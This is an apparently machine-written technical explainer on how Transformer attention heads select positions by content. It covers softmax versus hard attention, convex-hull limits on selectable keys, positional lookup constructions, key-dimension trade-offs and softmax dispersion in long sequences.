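# Argmax selection in attention: how Transformer heads look up positions by content, and what this lets Transformers compute

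## How an attention head works, and when softmax becomes argmax

A Transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) into a sequence of vectors and refines those vectors over a fixed number of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use it. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the sequence. A head gives every position a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the information at those positions.

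When one score is much higher than the rest, softmax gives that position almost all the weight, and the weighted average is nearly a copy of that position's value. The argmax of a function is the input at which the function is largest, and argmax selection is the ideal case in which the head copies from the highest-scoring position alone. The head then works like a table lookup, with the tokens in the sequence determining which entry it retrieves. Much of the theory of what Transformers can and cannot compute relies on this operation.

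### One token through one layer

Let the input be the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$. The model first assigns to position $i$ the vector

$$x_i = \mathrm{WE}(w_i) + \mathrm{PE}(i).$$

The embedding WE is a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The position encoding PE depends only on the position $i$. Vaswani and colleagues added it because nothing else in their network represents the order of the tokens.

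Each head has three matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. Multiplying them with the vector at a position gives that position's query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The head then computes scores, weights and an output:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad c_i = W_O \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

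The score $s_{ij}$ is the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$, divided by the square root of the key dimension $d_k$. The middle formula is the softmax function, which makes each weight positive and proportional to the exponential of its score. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is large, researchers say position $i$ "attends to" position $j$. A fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the weighted sum of the values back to the dimension of the original vectors.

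If the coordinates of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues divided the dot product by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because they suspected that, when $d_k$ is large, the unscaled scores would push softmax into a region where its gradients nearly vanish. In effect, the division makes a head's selection less sharp.

A layer usually has several heads with separate matrices, and it adds their outputs to the vector that was already there. A feed-forward network then processes each position on its own and adds its result too:

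$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_h c_i^{(h)}, \qquad x_i'' = x_i' + W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 x_i' + b_1) + b_2.$$

The original Transformer used vectors of 512 numbers and had eight heads per layer, each with keys of 64 numbers. Having several heads lets a position attend to several places at once, whereas a single head would have to blend their contents. The feed-forward network can transform what a head retrieves, but it does not move information between positions.

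Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output to it. Each layer's output therefore stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it, so a later head can use the result of an earlier lookup as part of its query.

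Language models learn to predict each token from those before it. Training processes all positions at once, so position $i$ must not use information from later positions. Causal masking prevents this by setting $s_{ij} = -\infty$ whenever $j > i$, which makes the weight exactly 0. Strict causal masking also excludes position $i$ itself. Real models rescale their vectors in each layer too, which is called layer normalisation. Many theoretical papers omit this step, but Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) warn in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that it can drastically change what the network can compute, depending on how it is modelled.

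### Four tokens by hand

For example, an attention head reading the sequence "b a c ?" might need to write, at the question mark, the position of the letter b. Each position has a vector of six coordinates. The first four mark the token (a, b, c or ?), the fifth holds the position number, and the sixth is free space that starts at 0. The b at position 1 has the vector $(0,1,0,0,1,0)$, and the question mark at position 4 has $(0,0,0,1,4,0)$.

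We choose $W_K$ to copy the first four coordinates, so the key of b is $(0,1,0,0)$. $W_Q$ turns a question mark into the query $(2,4,0,0)$ and any other token into zeros. $W_V$ copies the position number, and $W_O$ writes the result into the sixth coordinate.

At the question mark, the query has a dot product of 4 with the key of b, 2 with the key of a, and 0 with the other two. The key dimension is 4, so dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ leaves the scores 2, 1, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.107. The weights are therefore 0.610, 0.225, 0.083 and 0.083, and the head writes

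$$0.610 \cdot 1 + 0.225 \cdot 2 + 0.083 \cdot 3 + 0.083 \cdot 4 \approx 1.64.$$

The right answer is 1. The b has by far the largest weight, but the other three positions share 39 per cent, which is enough to make the copied value wrong.

The same head also runs at the other positions, where the query is all zeros, so every score is 0 and the weights are equal. At position 2, for instance, the head writes 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. Because the weights must add up to 1, a head cannot attend to nothing. The closest alternative is to attend to a position whose value is zero.

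Dividing the scores by a number $\tau$, the temperature, before applying softmax makes the selection sharper or blunter:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_m e^{s_m/\tau}}.$$

At the question mark, three temperatures give these results:

| Temperature | Weight on b | Weight on a | Weight on c | Weight on ? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 1.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.853 | 0.115 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 1.19 |
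| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000002 | 1.00005 |

The gap is the difference between the highest score and the next lower one, here $2 - 1 = 1$. With a gap of $\gamma$, the largest weight is $e^{\gamma/\tau}$ times the next lower one. For a gap of 1, this factor is about 2.7 at temperature 1, 7.4 at 0.5 and 22,000 at 0.1. Only the ratio of gap to temperature matters, so an ordinary Transformer needs no separate temperature setting. Multiplying $W_Q$ by ten has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1. In a long sequence, though, the small weights of many other positions add up, so a gap that is large enough for four tokens may be too small for a million.

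### Ties, and three rules for the weights

If we replace the c with a second b, the sequence becomes "b a b ?" and the scores at the question mark are 2, 1, 2 and 0. Positions 1 and 3 tie for the highest score, so the highest score no longer identifies a single position.

Theorists handle this with idealised weighting rules. Let $M$ be the set of positions that reach the highest score, and $|M|$ their number. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, define the alternatives to softmax as follows:

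- Leftmost unique-hard attention gives weight 1 to the first position in $M$ and 0 to all others. The rightmost version takes the last position in $M$ instead.
- Average-hard attention, also called saturated attention, gives weight $1/|M|$ to every position in $M$ and 0 to all others.

On the tied sequence the rules disagree:

| Rule | Weights on b, a, b, ? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.399, 0.147, 0.399, 0.054 | 2.11 |
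| Softmax, temperature 0.5 | 0.464, 0.063, 0.464, 0.009 | 2.02 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 0.49999, 0.00002, 0.49999, 0.000000001 | 2.00 |
| Leftmost unique-hard | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Rightmost unique-hard | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 3 |
| Average-hard | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 | 2 |

Average-hard attention outputs 2, the only one of the first three positions without a b. Averaging positions is useless for a lookup, but it makes the output depend on every tied position, which selecting a single position cannot do.

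As the temperature falls, softmax approaches the average-hard rule. It gives equal scores equal weights at every temperature. To imitate unique-hard attention with softmax, Yang and colleagues therefore break ties first by adding a small term to each score that favours earlier or later positions.

Average-hard attention and softmax give different results when scores are nearly tied. If the score of the second b rises by 0.001, the output of average-hard attention jumps from 2 to 3, because $M$ now contains only position 3. The output of softmax at temperature 0.1 moves from 2.000 to 2.005. Under the hard rules, even the smallest difference in score determines which position is selected, so a construction that relies on them may fail when the gap is narrow.

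Average-hard attention goes back to *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019). They proved that a Transformer that may keep producing output vectors can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. Their proof uses fractions of unlimited precision. The exponentials in softmax can produce weights that are not fractions, while average-hard attention gives each of $r$ tied positions a weight of $1/r$. Hard attention also lets the Transformer attend directly to one chosen position, which in their proof is the most recent step at which the machine visited a given cell of its tape.

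*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) adopted hard attention but broke ties by choosing the first position. It used this version to prove impossibility results without assumptions about activation functions or the size of the weights. Both works called their version "hard attention", and the separate names came later, so the older literature is still easy to misread.

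Hahn also had an empirical reason, since studies of trained models had found that attention often concentrates on one or a few positions and that the most important heads are clearly focused. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, report a similar argument for average-hard attention as a realistic approximation of trained networks. This is a good reason to study the hard rules, but it does not show that a hard-attention network and a real one compute the same functions. Even when one position has a weight of 0.99995, the others still contribute slightly to the output, and later layers may amplify that contribution.

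### Content, position and experts

The head in the example finds the b wherever it is. In "b a c ?" it gives most weight to position 1, and in "a c b ?" to position 3. The selection is content-dependent because the target depends on the tokens. In a head that always attends to the previous position, the queries and keys draw only on the position encoding, so the weights are the same for every text of a given length. Many useful selections use both content and position. Finding "the most recent b", for example, requires the letter to narrow down the candidates and the position to choose among them.

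Pérez and colleagues showed that when their Transformer uses only content, with no position encodings, it gives the same output for any reordering of its input. It therefore cannot tell "abab" from "aabb".

As Elhage and colleagues stress, a head can match on one feature and copy another. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine the attention weights, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies. The example head matches letters and copies a position number.

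Mixture-of-experts models also select by highest score, which is easy to confuse with attention. These models replace the feed-forward network with several smaller ones, called experts. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) describes the standard scheme, in which a router computes one score per expert from the token's own vector and keeps the $K$ highest. We can read the router's weights as one learned vector per expert. The router takes the dot product of the token's vector with each of them, much as a head does with a query and its keys.

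But a router chooses among a fixed set of subnetworks, whereas a head chooses among positions whose keys the model computes afresh from each input. An expert's output also returns to the token it was computed from, so *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes the whole block as a token-wise mapping. Some models reverse the choice and let each expert take its $k$ highest-scoring tokens, which *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) calls expert choice routing. Tokens then compete for places, but only attention copies one token's content to another.

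### What an expressivity claim says

Theorists usually treat Transformers as recognisers when comparing them with other models of computation. The network reads a string of symbols, and a final step turns the vector at one position, typically the last, into yes or no. A formal language is the set of strings for which the answer should be yes. Transformers can recognise a language if a single setting of the weights gives the right answer on every string of every length.

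The claim concerns existence. It leaves open whether training would ever find those weights, though training certainly cannot find weights that do not exist.

Strobl and colleagues defend considering every input length, even though real models have a maximum. They argue that fixing a maximum makes every language finite, so many distinctions between languages disappear. They add that the practical maximum keeps growing and that some theoretical limits already appear on short inputs. They cite experiments from 2020 in which Transformers failed to learn parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s) on strings of 2 to 50 bits.

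Claims about what Transformers can compute mean very little without limits on the network's resources. If depth could grow with input length, the network would get extra steps of computation for every extra token, so theorists normally fix the number of layers. They often fix the number of heads too, but this matters less because several layers with one head each can replace one layer with several heads. In some results, width can grow with input length, so each maximum length needs its own network.

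With unlimited precision, a single fraction can store an unlimited amount of information, which no actual number format can do. But if the number of bits is constant, a head can't spread its attention evenly over a long input, because each of the $n$ positions needs a weight of $1/n$, which rounds down to zero when $n$ is large. A common compromise is to let the number of bits grow in proportion to $\log n$, so that doubling the input length adds only a constant number of bits.

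A position encoding that depends on the input length can also give a Transformer unrealistic power. For example, if the encoding for inputs of length $n$ contained a 1 when the $n$-th computer program eventually halts and a 0 when it runs forever, the Transformer could solve a problem that no computer can solve just by reading that number. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, therefore ask that anything that depends on the length be easy to compute. Tokens that the model writes before answering are another resource, and researchers should state how many a result allows.

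### Circuits as a yardstick

With depth fixed, a Transformer resembles a Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates without loops that takes bits as input and produces one bit. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a language needs a family of circuits, one for each length. Three classes of such families matter for attention, and in all of them the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length $n$:

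- AC0 has constant depth and uses AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR may take any number of inputs.
- TC0 also has constant depth and adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.
- NC1 uses gates with at most two inputs, but its depth may grow in proportion to $\log n$.

Every problem in AC0 is also in TC0, and every problem in TC0 is also in NC1.

Parity and majority are two simple problems that are in TC0 but provably not in AC0. Computing parity means deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. (Hahn defines it with an even number, which only swaps yes and no.) Computing majority means deciding whether more than half of the bits are 1. Parity is hard for AC0 because flipping any bit reverses the answer. A circuit of logarithmic depth can compute parity by combining the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, which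 takes ten rounds for 1,024 bits.

Most researchers believe that NC1 contains problems outside TC0, but no one has proved it. The usual candidate is the problem of composing a long list of rearrangements of five objects and deciding whether every object ends up where it started. Few separations have been proved at this level. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed it as open whether TC0 equals even the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time.

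The known upper bound on what a Transformer can compute depends on its weighting rule. Transformers that answer without writing intermediate tokens are known to compute only functions in AC0 if they use unique-hard attention, and only functions in TC0 if they use average-hard or softmax attention with logarithmic precision.

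## What a head can match: lookups by dot product

Because every attention score is the dot product of a query with a key, some keys can never score higher than all the others, whatever the query is.

### Which keys can win

Suppose the key $k_m$ is a weighted average of other keys, $k_m = \sum_{j \neq m} \lambda_j k_j$, where the weights $\lambda_j$ are not negative and add up to 1. Then for any query $q$,

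$$q \cdot k_m = \sum_{j \neq m} \lambda_j \,(q \cdot k_j) \;\le\; \max_{j \neq m}\; q \cdot k_j.$$

A key in the convex hull of the other keys (the set of all their weighted averages) can never be the only key with the highest score. For any query, its score is a weighted average of the other keys' scores, so it can at best tie with the largest of them.

Conversely, if $k_m$ lies outside the hull of the other keys, a line (in two dimensions) or a plane (in three) separates it from them. A query perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the side containing $k_m$, gives position $m$ the highest score.

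If three positions have the one-dimensional keys 1, 2 and 3, a positive query selects 3, a negative query selects 1, and a query of zero ties all three. No query selects 2 alone, because 2 is the average of the other two keys and its score is therefore the average of theirs. Adding a second coordinate, $-j^2$, to each key $j$ gives the keys $(1,-1)$, $(2,-4)$ and $(3,-9)$. The query $(4,1)$ then gives the scores 3, 4 and 3, so it selects the middle key. This is possible because the new keys lie on a parabola, and a parabola curves, so none of its points is an average of the others.

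*Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) established the condition for the dot product that scores each word in a language model's vocabulary as a possible next word. A word whose vector lies inside the hull of the other words' vectors can never be the most probable. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, applied the argument to attention and showed that layer normalisation helps. Apart from its learned parameters, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and rescales the vector to length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is its dimension. All the vectors then lie on a sphere, and no point on a sphere is a weighted average of other points on it.

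To test this, Brody and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with vectors of only 8 numbers. Between 32 and 51 per cent of the keys in each layer were unselectable without the rescaling, and none were with it. They expect the problem to matter less in wide models, since a point in many dimensions rarely falls inside the hull of the others. Consistent with this, *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports a check of two language models in which every output word could receive the highest score.

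However, this guarantee applies to the normalised vector before $W_K$ acts on it. Brody and colleagues call this vector the "key" and count $W_K$ as part of the query. In most models $W_K$ maps the vector to far fewer dimensions, which flattens the sphere into a filled ball, where one key can again lie between others. So layer normalisation ensures that, for any given position, some choice of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can select it, but a particular head may still have keys it cannot select.

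### Fetching the value at a given position

Many theoretical constructions need a lookup by position, in which a token that has computed a number $q$ copies the value stored at position $q$. In *The Transformer Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues collect four ways to do this, which differ in how queries and keys encode positions. The gaps below are between dot products before division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The division shrinks them, but scaling up $W_Q$ can undo that.

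The obvious code gives each position its own coordinate. The key of position $j$ has a 1 in coordinate $j$ and 0 elsewhere, and the query for position $q$ has a 1 in coordinate $q$ and 0 elsewhere. Position $q$ then scores 1 and all others score 0. This one-hot code needs as many dimensions as there are positions, which is impractical for long sequences.

**Near-orthogonal codes** save most of that width by letting the keys overlap slightly. Give each of $N$ positions a random vector $x_j$ with $m$ coordinates, each equal to $1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$. The dot product of such a vector with itself is 1, and with another one it is usually close to 0 because the signs cancel. To keep all of these overlaps below $\varepsilon$, it is enough to take

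$$m = \left\lceil \frac{12k}{\varepsilon^2} \log(2N) \right\rceil,$$

and the random draw then fails with probability at most $1/N^k$. For a million positions, with $\varepsilon = 1/4$ and $k = 1$, this gives 2,786 dimensions instead of a million, and doubling the number of positions adds only about 133 more. The gap is at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$ however long the sequence is.

**Quadratic maximisation** uses the parabola and needs only two dimensions. The query is $(q, 1)$ and the key is $(2j, -j^2)$, so the score is

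$$2qj - j^2 = q^2 - (q-j)^2.$$

The score is highest at $j = q$, and every other position scores at least 1 less. For $q = 3$, positions 1 to 5 score 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. However, the numbers in the keys grow with the square of the position. At position one million, the key contains $10^{12}$, but the highest score is still only 1 above the next highest. 32-bit floating-point numbers represent every whole number only up to $2^{24} = 4{,}096^2$, so beyond position 4,096, rounding can erase this difference.

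**The layer-norm hash** keeps the numbers small by applying layer normalisation to the vector $(x, 1, -x, -1)$. Its mean is already zero, so the step only rescales it:

$$\mathrm{lh}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{x^2+1}}\;(x,\, 1,\, -x,\, -1).$$

The query is $\mathrm{lh}(q)$, the key is $\mathrm{lh}(j)$, and their dot product is 4 times the cosine of the angle between the directions $(q,1)$ and $(j,1)$. It reaches its maximum of 4 only at $j = q$. The directions for neighboring positions get closer together as the positions increase, so the gap between the two highest scores shrinks. For $q = 3$, positions 1 to 5 score about 3.578, 3.960, 4, 3.988 and 3.969, and the gap is about 0.012. For $q = 100$, it is about 0.00000002.

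If $\mathrm{lh}(a,b)$ is the normalised vector $(a, b, -a, -b)$, then $\mathrm{lh}(cx, c) = \mathrm{lh}(x)$ for any positive $c$. This makes the hash useful because a head that counts by averaging over $i$ positions produces $x/i$ instead of $x$, and normalisation cancels the unknown factor $1/i$. Standard Transformers cannot use the hash unchanged, because layer normalisation acts on the whole residual stream and the other values stored at a position would distort the scale. Yang and colleagues therefore add a linear map before layer normalisation to mask the other coordinates.

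| Construction | Key dimension for $N$ positions | Size of key entries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | $N$ | at most 1 | 1 |
| Near-orthogonal codes | proportional to $\log N$ | $1/\sqrt{m}$ | at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$ |
| Quadratic maximisation | 2 | up to $N^2$ | 1 |
| Layer-norm hash | 4 | below $\sqrt{2}$ | about $2/q^4$ for large $q$ |

No cleverer code can have a fixed dimension, bounded entries and a constant gap all at once. Suppose all keys have length at most $R$, all queries have length at most $B$, and each of $N$ keys wins for some query with a gap of at least $\gamma$. Any two keys must then be at least $\gamma/B$ apart, since otherwise no allowed query could separate their scores by $\gamma$. Only a limited number of points that far apart fit into a ball of radius $R$ in $d$ dimensions, which gives

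$$N \le \left(1 + \frac{2RB}{\gamma}\right)^{d}.$$

With $R$, $B$ and $\gamma$ fixed, $d$ must grow at least in proportion to $\log N$, and near-orthogonal codes achieve this rate. Softmax requires slightly more, because the gap it needs grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

### Matching tokens

The same codes work for tokens. The key encodes which token is at a position, and the vocabulary size $V$ replaces $N$. Two dimensions are again enough in principle. If we space the tokens evenly around a circle of radius 1, a match scores 1 and the nearest wrong token scores $\cos(2\pi/V)$. The gap between the two scores is about $20/V^2$, or 0.000000008 for a vocabulary of 50,000.

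Besides its tiny gap, the circle has a second weakness, which is that it works only if each position holds exactly one item. A residual stream often carries several features at once, and the sum of two points on a circle lies in the direction of a third token between them. Near-orthogonal codes work better because the sum of two codes has a dot product of about 1 with each of them and at most $2\varepsilon$ with any other.

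The token a head looks up may be missing from the sequence, unlike a position number, but the head must still attend to something. One solution is to put a marker at the start of the sequence and give it a score between those of a mismatch and a match, such as one half. The head then attends to the marker, whose value can be zero, until a match appears.

A token may also occur several times, and its identical keys then tie. To pick one of them, Yang and colleagues append a coordinate $\gamma$ to the query and a coordinate $t(j)$ to the key, which adds $\gamma\, t(j)$ to the score. The choice of $t$ decides which match wins:

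- With $t(j) = j/n$ or $t(j) = -1/j$, the latest match wins.
- With $t(j) = -j/n$ or $t(j) = 1/j$, the earliest match wins.

Because $t$ varies by less than 1 across the sequence, the extra term cannot raise a mismatch's score above a match's as long as $\gamma$ is smaller than the original gap between them. In the sequence "b a b ?", the scores at the question mark were 2, 1, 2 and 0. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $t(j) = j/4$, they become 2.125, 1.25, 2.375 and 0.5, so the second b scores highest. If the term is subtracted instead, they become 1.875, 0.75, 1.625 and $-0.5$, so the first b scores highest.

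The term $-1/j$, unlike $j/n$, does not require the model to know the length of the sequence in advance, but it leaves a much smaller gap between neighbouring matches near the end of a long sequence, about $\gamma/n^2$ instead of $\gamma/n$.

The convex hull also explains why these terms let a head select only the latest or the earliest match. If there are three b's, their keys differ only in $t(j)$, so they lie on a line and the middle one can't score higher than both of the others. A head needs a curved term such as $2qj - j^2$ to select the middle one, because that term favours the match nearest to position $q$.

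### The previous position

Predecessor heads perform a common lookup, copying information from position $i-1$ to position $i$. Quadratic maximisation does this with $q = i-1$, but simpler position encodings are enough if the weighting rule breaks ties in the right direction.

With strict causal masking, a score that increases with $j$, such as $j/n$, selects $i-1$, but with ordinary causal masking it would select $i$ itself. Yang and colleagues avoid this with a position encoding that only alternates between $-1$ and $1$. One head scores even positions highest, another scores odd positions highest, and both break ties to the right. At position 5, positions 2 and 4 tie in the first head, which selects 4. At position 6, the second head selects 5. The feed-forward network then keeps the first head's result when $i$ is odd and the second's when $i$ is even. A separate check handles position 1,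 which has no predecessor.

### What a small key dimension costs

Unlike the constructions, which use conveniently chosen codes, a trained model has to find its own. In *Thin Keys, Full Values*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers to read eight key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and to return that key's value. The model had four layers with four heads each and a vocabulary of 16 tokens. It reached 65.2 per cent accuracy with one key dimension per head and 100 per cent with two. This is what the hull condition would suggest, since only the two outermost keys on a line can be selected, while in a plane all 16 can be selected if they lie on a circle.

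A second task, copying the token from eight positions earlier, is harder to reconcile with it. The model reached 100 per cent accuracy with one key dimension per head, and Yao and colleagues conclude that selection by position needs only one dimension. But no single head with one-dimensional keys can select the position eight steps back at every point in the sequence, because that position's key usually lies between the keys of other positions. The trained network had two layers with four heads each, so it must have combined heads or used its feed-forward networks. Accuracy on a task therefore does not show what an individual head selects.

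In these tasks a query either matches a key or does not. Finding the closest key when none matches exactly is a more demanding job. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2025), in *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*, studied this nearest-neighbour search for points on a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. Given a point $y$ and candidates $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the layer should return the candidate nearest to $y$. Since

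$$\lVert x_j - y \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\, x_j \cdot y,$$

the nearest candidate is the one with the highest dot product. One head with key dimension $d$ solves the task for any number of candidates by using the points themselves as queries and keys.

Heads with a smaller key dimension $r$ (the *rank* of the head) see only an $r$-dimensional projection of each candidate. Amsel and colleagues proved that many such heads cannot make up for this, even with just two candidates at right angles to each other. If the allowed squared error $\varepsilon$ is below a constant divided by $d+1$, and $r \le d-3$, a single layer needs more than

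$$C \cdot 2^{\,d-(r+1)\log_2(2d/r)}$$

heads, where $C$ is a constant. For a fixed error and large $d$, the number still grows roughly like $(d/r)^{1/\varepsilon}$. The result even covers heads that turn the projected candidates into weights by some rule other than softmax.

Amsel and colleagues point out that most models have kept $r$ between 64 and 128 while the width $d$ has grown from 512 in the original Transformer to 8,192 in the largest LLaMA model. With $d = 8{,}192$ and $r = 128$, the formula gives $C \cdot 2^{7289}$ heads, compared with 64 in the usual design. This count applies to a task in which every direction matters equally and the error must be very small, whereas tokens in real text are not spread evenly over a sphere. With a second layer, a manageable number of low-rank heads can approximate the search on short sequences. Amsel and colleagues conjecture that this is not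 possible on long sequences, but the question is open.

### How many relations one layer can hold

A head may also have to match dissimilar tokens, such as a country and its capital. The model must then store the pairs in $W_Q$ and $W_K$. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) asked how many pairs fit in a given total key dimension $D_K$, which is the number of heads times the key dimension of each. The set-up has $m$ items and a fixed list of $m'$ directed links between them. Given any subset of the items, the layer must find every link whose two items are both present. Relations among three tokens fall outside this set-up because a score compares only two positions.

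A counting argument gives a lower bound. The query and key matrices together contain $2\, d_{\text{model}} D_K$ numbers, where $d_{\text{model}}$ is the width of the residual stream. If each number has a fixed count of bits, the layer has only so many possible settings, and it needs a different one for each possible list of links. It follows that $D_K$ must grow at least in proportion to

$$\frac{m'}{d_{\text{model}}} \log \frac{m^2}{m'}.$$

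If every item has exactly one partner, this is proportional to $m \log m / d_{\text{model}}$. Adler matches this rate with a construction in a simplified layer, which takes the highest score across heads and applies a threshold instead of softmax. Each item receives a random code of about $\log m$ signs, which is its key. Its query is its partner's code. When $m$ exceeds $d_{\text{model}}$, the items' vectors overlap in the residual stream, so reading one item picks up traces of the others. The construction limits this noise by assigning only $d_{\text{model}}$ items to each head. If a single head handles all the items in the same way, the required dimension rises to at least the order of $m^2 \log m / d_{\text{model}}^2$, though a different single-head design might do better. With softmax, Adler's construction needs one more factor of $\log m$.

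Adler then trained the simplified layer with 64 to 512 items and widths of 16 to 64. Accuracy rose sharply within a narrow range of $D_K$, and the smallest budget that reached an F1 score of 0.99 (a measure that combines missed and false links) followed

$$D_K^{*} \approx 1.19 \cdot \frac{m \log m}{d_{\text{model}}}.$$

The fit explains 94 per cent of the variance. At the threshold, each head had only 5 to 24 key dimensions, with a median of 11. So gradient descent came within a constant factor of the theoretical limit, at least in a layer that had no softmax or values and used fixed random item vectors.

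Several heads also outperformed one in a complete one-layer Transformer that used 6,144 token vectors from the language model GPT-2. With two or more heads, accuracy climbed towards 100 per cent as $D_K$ rose to 512. With one head and a $D_K$ of 256 or more, accuracy collapsed to zero in many training runs and stalled near 81 per cent in the others. The collapses look more like training failures than a limit on what one head can store.

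Adler's results favour many narrow heads, while those of Amsel and colleagues favour a few wide ones, because the tasks differ. A fixed list of pairs can be divided among heads, each with its own short codes. Comparing two arbitrary points depends on all their coordinates together, so that task cannot be divided among heads.

The number of heads also matters when a task requires several selections. To add the largest and smallest numbers in a list, for instance, a layer has to find two positions. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*, proved that a single layer can do such tasks with one head per selection and only two dimensions per head. With fewer heads, the feed-forward network has to separate the selected values after they have been blended, and the number of parameters it needs grows exponentially with the length of the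 sequence. Their proof assumes a limit on the size of the weights, and Yu and colleagues note that very large weights would remove the exponential growth.

Language models seem to need fewer key dimensions than they have. Yao and colleagues trained two models with about 7 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, one with 128 key dimensions per head and one with 32. The models had almost the same perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text), at 9.3 and 9.2 respectively. In a model with about 100 million parameters, cutting the key dimensions to a quarter raised perplexity by 4.3 per cent.

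Measurements of existing models are consistent with this. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, 50 to 60 of the 128 dimensions account for 90 per cent of the variation in queries and keys, according to *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (2026). *Loki* (2024) reports that queries and keys in two Llama models also occupy few dimensions, while the values occupy nearly all of theirs.

But a dimension with little variation can decide which of two close scores is higher. Yao and colleagues compressed the keys of Mistral-7B to a quarter of their size, then retrained its queries and keys on encyclopedia text. The model's perplexity was only 2 per cent higher than that of an uncompressed model with the same extra training, but the share of school mathematics problems it solved fell from 29.9 to 25.8 per cent. Retraining on similar mathematics problems instead of encyclopedia text closed most of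 that gap.

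## How sharply softmax can select in long sequences

In each of these lookups the correct position scores highest, but in a long sequence the small weights on the other positions can add up to more than the weight on the correct one.

Suppose one of $n$ positions beats all the others by the same gap $g$. Subtracting a constant from every score does not change softmax, so we can give the winner a score of 0 and each rival a score of $-g$. The winner's weight is then

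$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-g}}.$$

If one position scores 10 higher than all the others, and the others score equally, softmax gives it a weight of about 0.96 among a thousand positions but only 0.02 among a million. A weight of 0.99 requires a gap of 11.5 for a thousand positions and 18.4 for a million. The required gap grows logarithmically with sequence length, increasing by about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) each time the length grows tenfold.

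A similar bound holds for any scores, including ties at the top. If the highest score leads the next lower one by at least $g$, each losing position has a weight of at most $e^{-g}$, and all of them together have at most $n e^{-g}$. The winners fall short of their average-hard weights by the same total, so

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left|\alpha_j^{\text{hard}} - \alpha_j^{\text{soft}}\right| \le 2n\,e^{-g}.$$

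The head's output is wrong by at most this amount times the largest value.

The factor $n$ appears because the bound treats every rival as a runner-up. In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang and colleagues removed it for scores that fall by at least $g$ with every step away from the winner, on both sides. The exponentials of the rivals then add up to at most

$$2\left(e^{-g} + e^{-2g} + e^{-3g} + \dots\right) = \frac{2e^{-g}}{1-e^{-g}},$$

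however long the sequence is, and the total error in the weights is at most $4e^{-g}$. Quadratic maximisation produces scores of this shape. Even when such a head copies the position number itself, which can be as large as $n$, the error is at most $1.5\,e^{-g}$ for $g \ge 1$. For $g = 3$ that is 0.075 at any length.

However, the range of scores must then grow with the sequence length $n$. If scores fall by $g$ with each step away from the highest-scoring position, the furthest position scores at least $g(n-1)/2$ lower.

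### Why bounded scores flatten out

In an ordinary Transformer the range of scores cannot grow in this way. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, considered a head whose scores all lie within a fixed spread $\delta$, the highest score minus the lowest. At temperature 1, every weight then satisfies

$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \;\le\; \alpha_j \;\le\; \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}.$$

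As the sequence length $n$ grows, all attention weights shrink towards zero, which is called dispersion. This provably happens eventually in every head that attends to the whole sequence, provided the input vectors come from a finite set. Feed-forward networks are continuous and attention only averages vectors, so the vectors, and therefore the scores, stay within bounds that don't depend on $n$.

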